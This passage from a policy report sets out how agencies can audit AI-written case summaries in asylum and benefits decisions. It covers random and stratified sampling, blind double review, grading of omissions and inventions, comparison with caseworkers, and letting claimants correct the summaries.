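The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, which will need to separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. EIN reports an Open Rights Group calculation that monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Ministers cannot cite these figures as evidence of faster decisions, but staffing and the mix of asylum claims could also explain them.

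### Audits of benefits and clinical notes

US unemployment insurance has a much older system of audits. Under the federal Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, each state draws random samples of payments and refusals every week. Investigators reopen each sampled case and can contact the claimant and the employer, so they may find evidence that the original file lacked. States sample refusals separately for low past earnings, for the way the job ended, and for other reasons such as not looking for work. A state normally examines 150 refusals of each type a year, about three quarters as many cases as the Home Office's whole check.

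States also score a sample of decisions on disputed claims for quality every quarter. Reviewers mark whether the adjudicator obtained enough information from the claimant, the employer and other sources, and separately whether they applied the law correctly. Even a decision that fits everything in the file therefore scores lower if nobody asked an important question. The Home Office could add a similar criterion to its form.

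These American audits examine decisions rather than summaries. If an adjudicator noticed a bad summary and worked around it, the decision would pass the audit and the tool's fault would go unrecorded. An agency needs to audit both to learn where the tool fails and whether staff catch the failures.

The inspector general's finding on automated veterans' claims led VA to change its system, which shows the value of an outside auditor. The Home Office's specialists, however, work for the department that runs the tool.

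The best model for counting omissions separately comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare notes written by a language model with transcripts of consultations. They found invented content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions affecting 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells software for writing such notes.

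There were nine times as many omissions as inventions, although the two percentages, which have different denominators, make omissions look only a little over twice as common. The clinicians graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They judged 84 inventions and 286 omissions to be major. An invention was therefore more likely to be major, but omissions made up 77% of the major errors. An audit that failed these notes only for inventions would have missed most of the errors that could harm a patient.

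### Drawing the sample

A sound audit starts with a complete log of the summaries. For each one, the software should save the exact text the official saw, along with the model and prompt versions. Reviewers shouldn't regenerate the summary, because the same interview can produce different text each time. Illingworth rebuilt the Home Office's unpublished prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how the output changes. The log also gives the true number of summaries, so nobody has to estimate it from monthly caseloads.

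The agency then draws the sample at random, by computer. It should keep a separate set of summaries that officials or claimants have complained about. These are useful for finding faults, but including them in the random sample would inflate the error rate.

A simple random sample may contain too few long files, or files in rare languages, to give a reliable failure rate for them. In a stratified sample, the agency divides the summaries into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's share of all summaries. Suppose the tool produces 8,000 summaries of short interviews and 2,000 of long ones. Reviewers check 200 from each group and fail 20 of the short ones (10%) and 60 of the long ones (30%). Pooling the 400 gives a failure rate of 20%, which is too high because long interviews make up half the sample but only a fifth of all summaries. The weighted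 estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin of d either side, the agency needs a sample of about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² summaries. If the expected rate is 20%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 250 summaries, and a margin of three points requires about 680. If the agency wants equally precise rates for separate groups, it needs that many summaries from each group.

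The agency should draw most of the sample before officials use the summaries, so that they can receive a corrected version. After the decision, it should add an extra sample of refused claims, where an undetected fault is most likely to have hurt someone.

### Reading the file before the summary

The reviewer first reads the file without the summary. Working from the elements of the legal test, they list the material facts, each with its page number, and the gaps. They open the summary only after finishing this list, then compare the two. A reviewer who starts with the summary tends to check the sentences in it, which helps them find invented details but makes it easy to miss a letter or question that the summary omits.

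Auditors should read the whole case file, even if the tool receives only part of it. If an interview conflicts with a medical report that the tool never received, they should record that conflict separately from the model's errors, as a limit of the tool's design. Otherwise the department might try to improve the prompt when it needs to give the tool more documents.

Two reviewers should do this independently for every summary in the sample, or at least for a random part that includes passes as well as failures. Simple agreement between them can be misleading because most summaries pass. Suppose two reviewers mark 200 summaries. Both pass 140, both fail 30, and they disagree on 30, with each failing 15 that the other passed. They agree on 85%. But each fails 22.5% of the summaries, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed chance:

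κ = (o − e)/(1 − e) = (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57,

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. At 0.57, the agency should look at the disagreements and tighten its definitions before it relies on the failure rate. A third reviewer can settle individual cases, but the agency should publish the original level of agreement too.

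The main objection is the staff time required. If each reviewer needs two hours per file, having two reviewers check each of 400 files takes 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A tool that produced 10,000 summaries a month and saved 23 minutes on each would save about 11,500 hours a quarter, so a quarterly audit of this size would use 14% of the time saved. An agency with far fewer claims could audit once a year instead.

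### Counting faults and grading their effect

For each summary, the reviewers separately count inventions, omissions, unreported gaps and false reports of gaps. The error rates use the same denominators as the scores for support, completeness and gaps.

Some sentences, such as "The claimant stopped work in March", contain more than one fault. Reviewers should record both the omission and the unreported gap, but count the summary as faulty only once.

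They then grade each fault by its possible effect on the decision. For the invented disability claim, the grades could work like this:

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Correcting the summary would change the result on the evidence already in the file | Leaves out clear evidence that the claimant needs help every night |
| Medium | Correcting it could change the result, depending on further evidence | Doesn't say that the scan report is missing |
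| Low | Correcting it could not change the result | Gives the wrong job title |

Reviewers should grade faults without knowing how the official decided. If they know the claimant won, they may dismiss a serious omission as harmless, even though another official might not notice it. They should also record whether each fault helped or hurt the claimant. A single fault graded as serious should fail a summary, however useful the rest is.

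The agency should decide how it will respond to bad results before it sees them. For example, it could suspend summaries of long interviews if more than 5% contain a high-grade fault. Without such a rule, a disappointing figure is easy to explain away, especially after launch, when managers are counting on the time saved.

### Comparing the tool with staff

A 14% failure rate is hard to interpret without the comparison with human staff that Ho and colleagues recommend. The agency can have caseworkers summarise some of the sampled files under their normal time limits. It can then put the AI and human summaries in the same layout and give them to reviewers who don't know which is which.

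Because each file has two summaries, the agency should compare them file by file. Suppose that, out of 100 files, both summaries have a material omission in 10 files, only the tool's summary does in 20, and only the caseworker's does in 8. The 10 shared failures don't help show which is better. If the tool and the staff were equally reliable, the other 28 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen only about 4% of the time, so this result would be fairly good evidence that the tool makes material omissions more often.

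If staff did not write summaries before the tool was introduced, staff-written summaries are the wrong comparison. A caseworker who worked from the full transcript and their own notes may have remembered facts that no short summary would include. In that case, the agency should also compare decisions made with and without the tool, and check which material facts each official took into account.

### Letting claimants correct the summary

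Claimants could find errors that reviewers miss, but the Home Office doesn't show asylum claimants the summary or specifically tell them about it. EIN reports that the barristers' legal opinion could help claimants challenge decisions made with the tool, but claimants who don't know about the summary have little reason to try.

The simplest remedy would be to send the claimant the summary with the interview record, before the decision. The claimant or their lawyer could mark anything wrong or missing and cite the relevant question number in the transcript. The caseworker would have to deal with each correction before deciding, and the log would keep both versions. A gap statement would be particularly useful because a disability claimant who reads that nobody asked about care at night, for example, can supply the answer without waiting for a phone call.

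Letting claimants check and correct the summary would take time, and some would need an interpreter or legal help. Some might also argue about wording or change their account. A deadline would limit the delay. Asking claimants to cite a question number would separate corrections of the summary from new evidence, which the caseworker can weigh under the usual rules. Claimants can already see and correct the transcript, so showing them an accurate summary gives them little new opportunity to invent things.

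The agency should use claimants' corrections to choose further files to examine, and the random sample to measure how common the faults are. The number of corrections wouldn't give an error rate, because claimants with lawyers would probably submit more of them. If few corrections came from claimants who speak a certain language, the summaries might be good or the claimants might not have understood the letter.

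Auditors or claimants will find some faults only after a refusal. If such a fault could have changed the result, the agency should tell the claimant and reconsider the decision. It should then search its log for other refusals that involved the same version of the tool and could be affected by the same fault.
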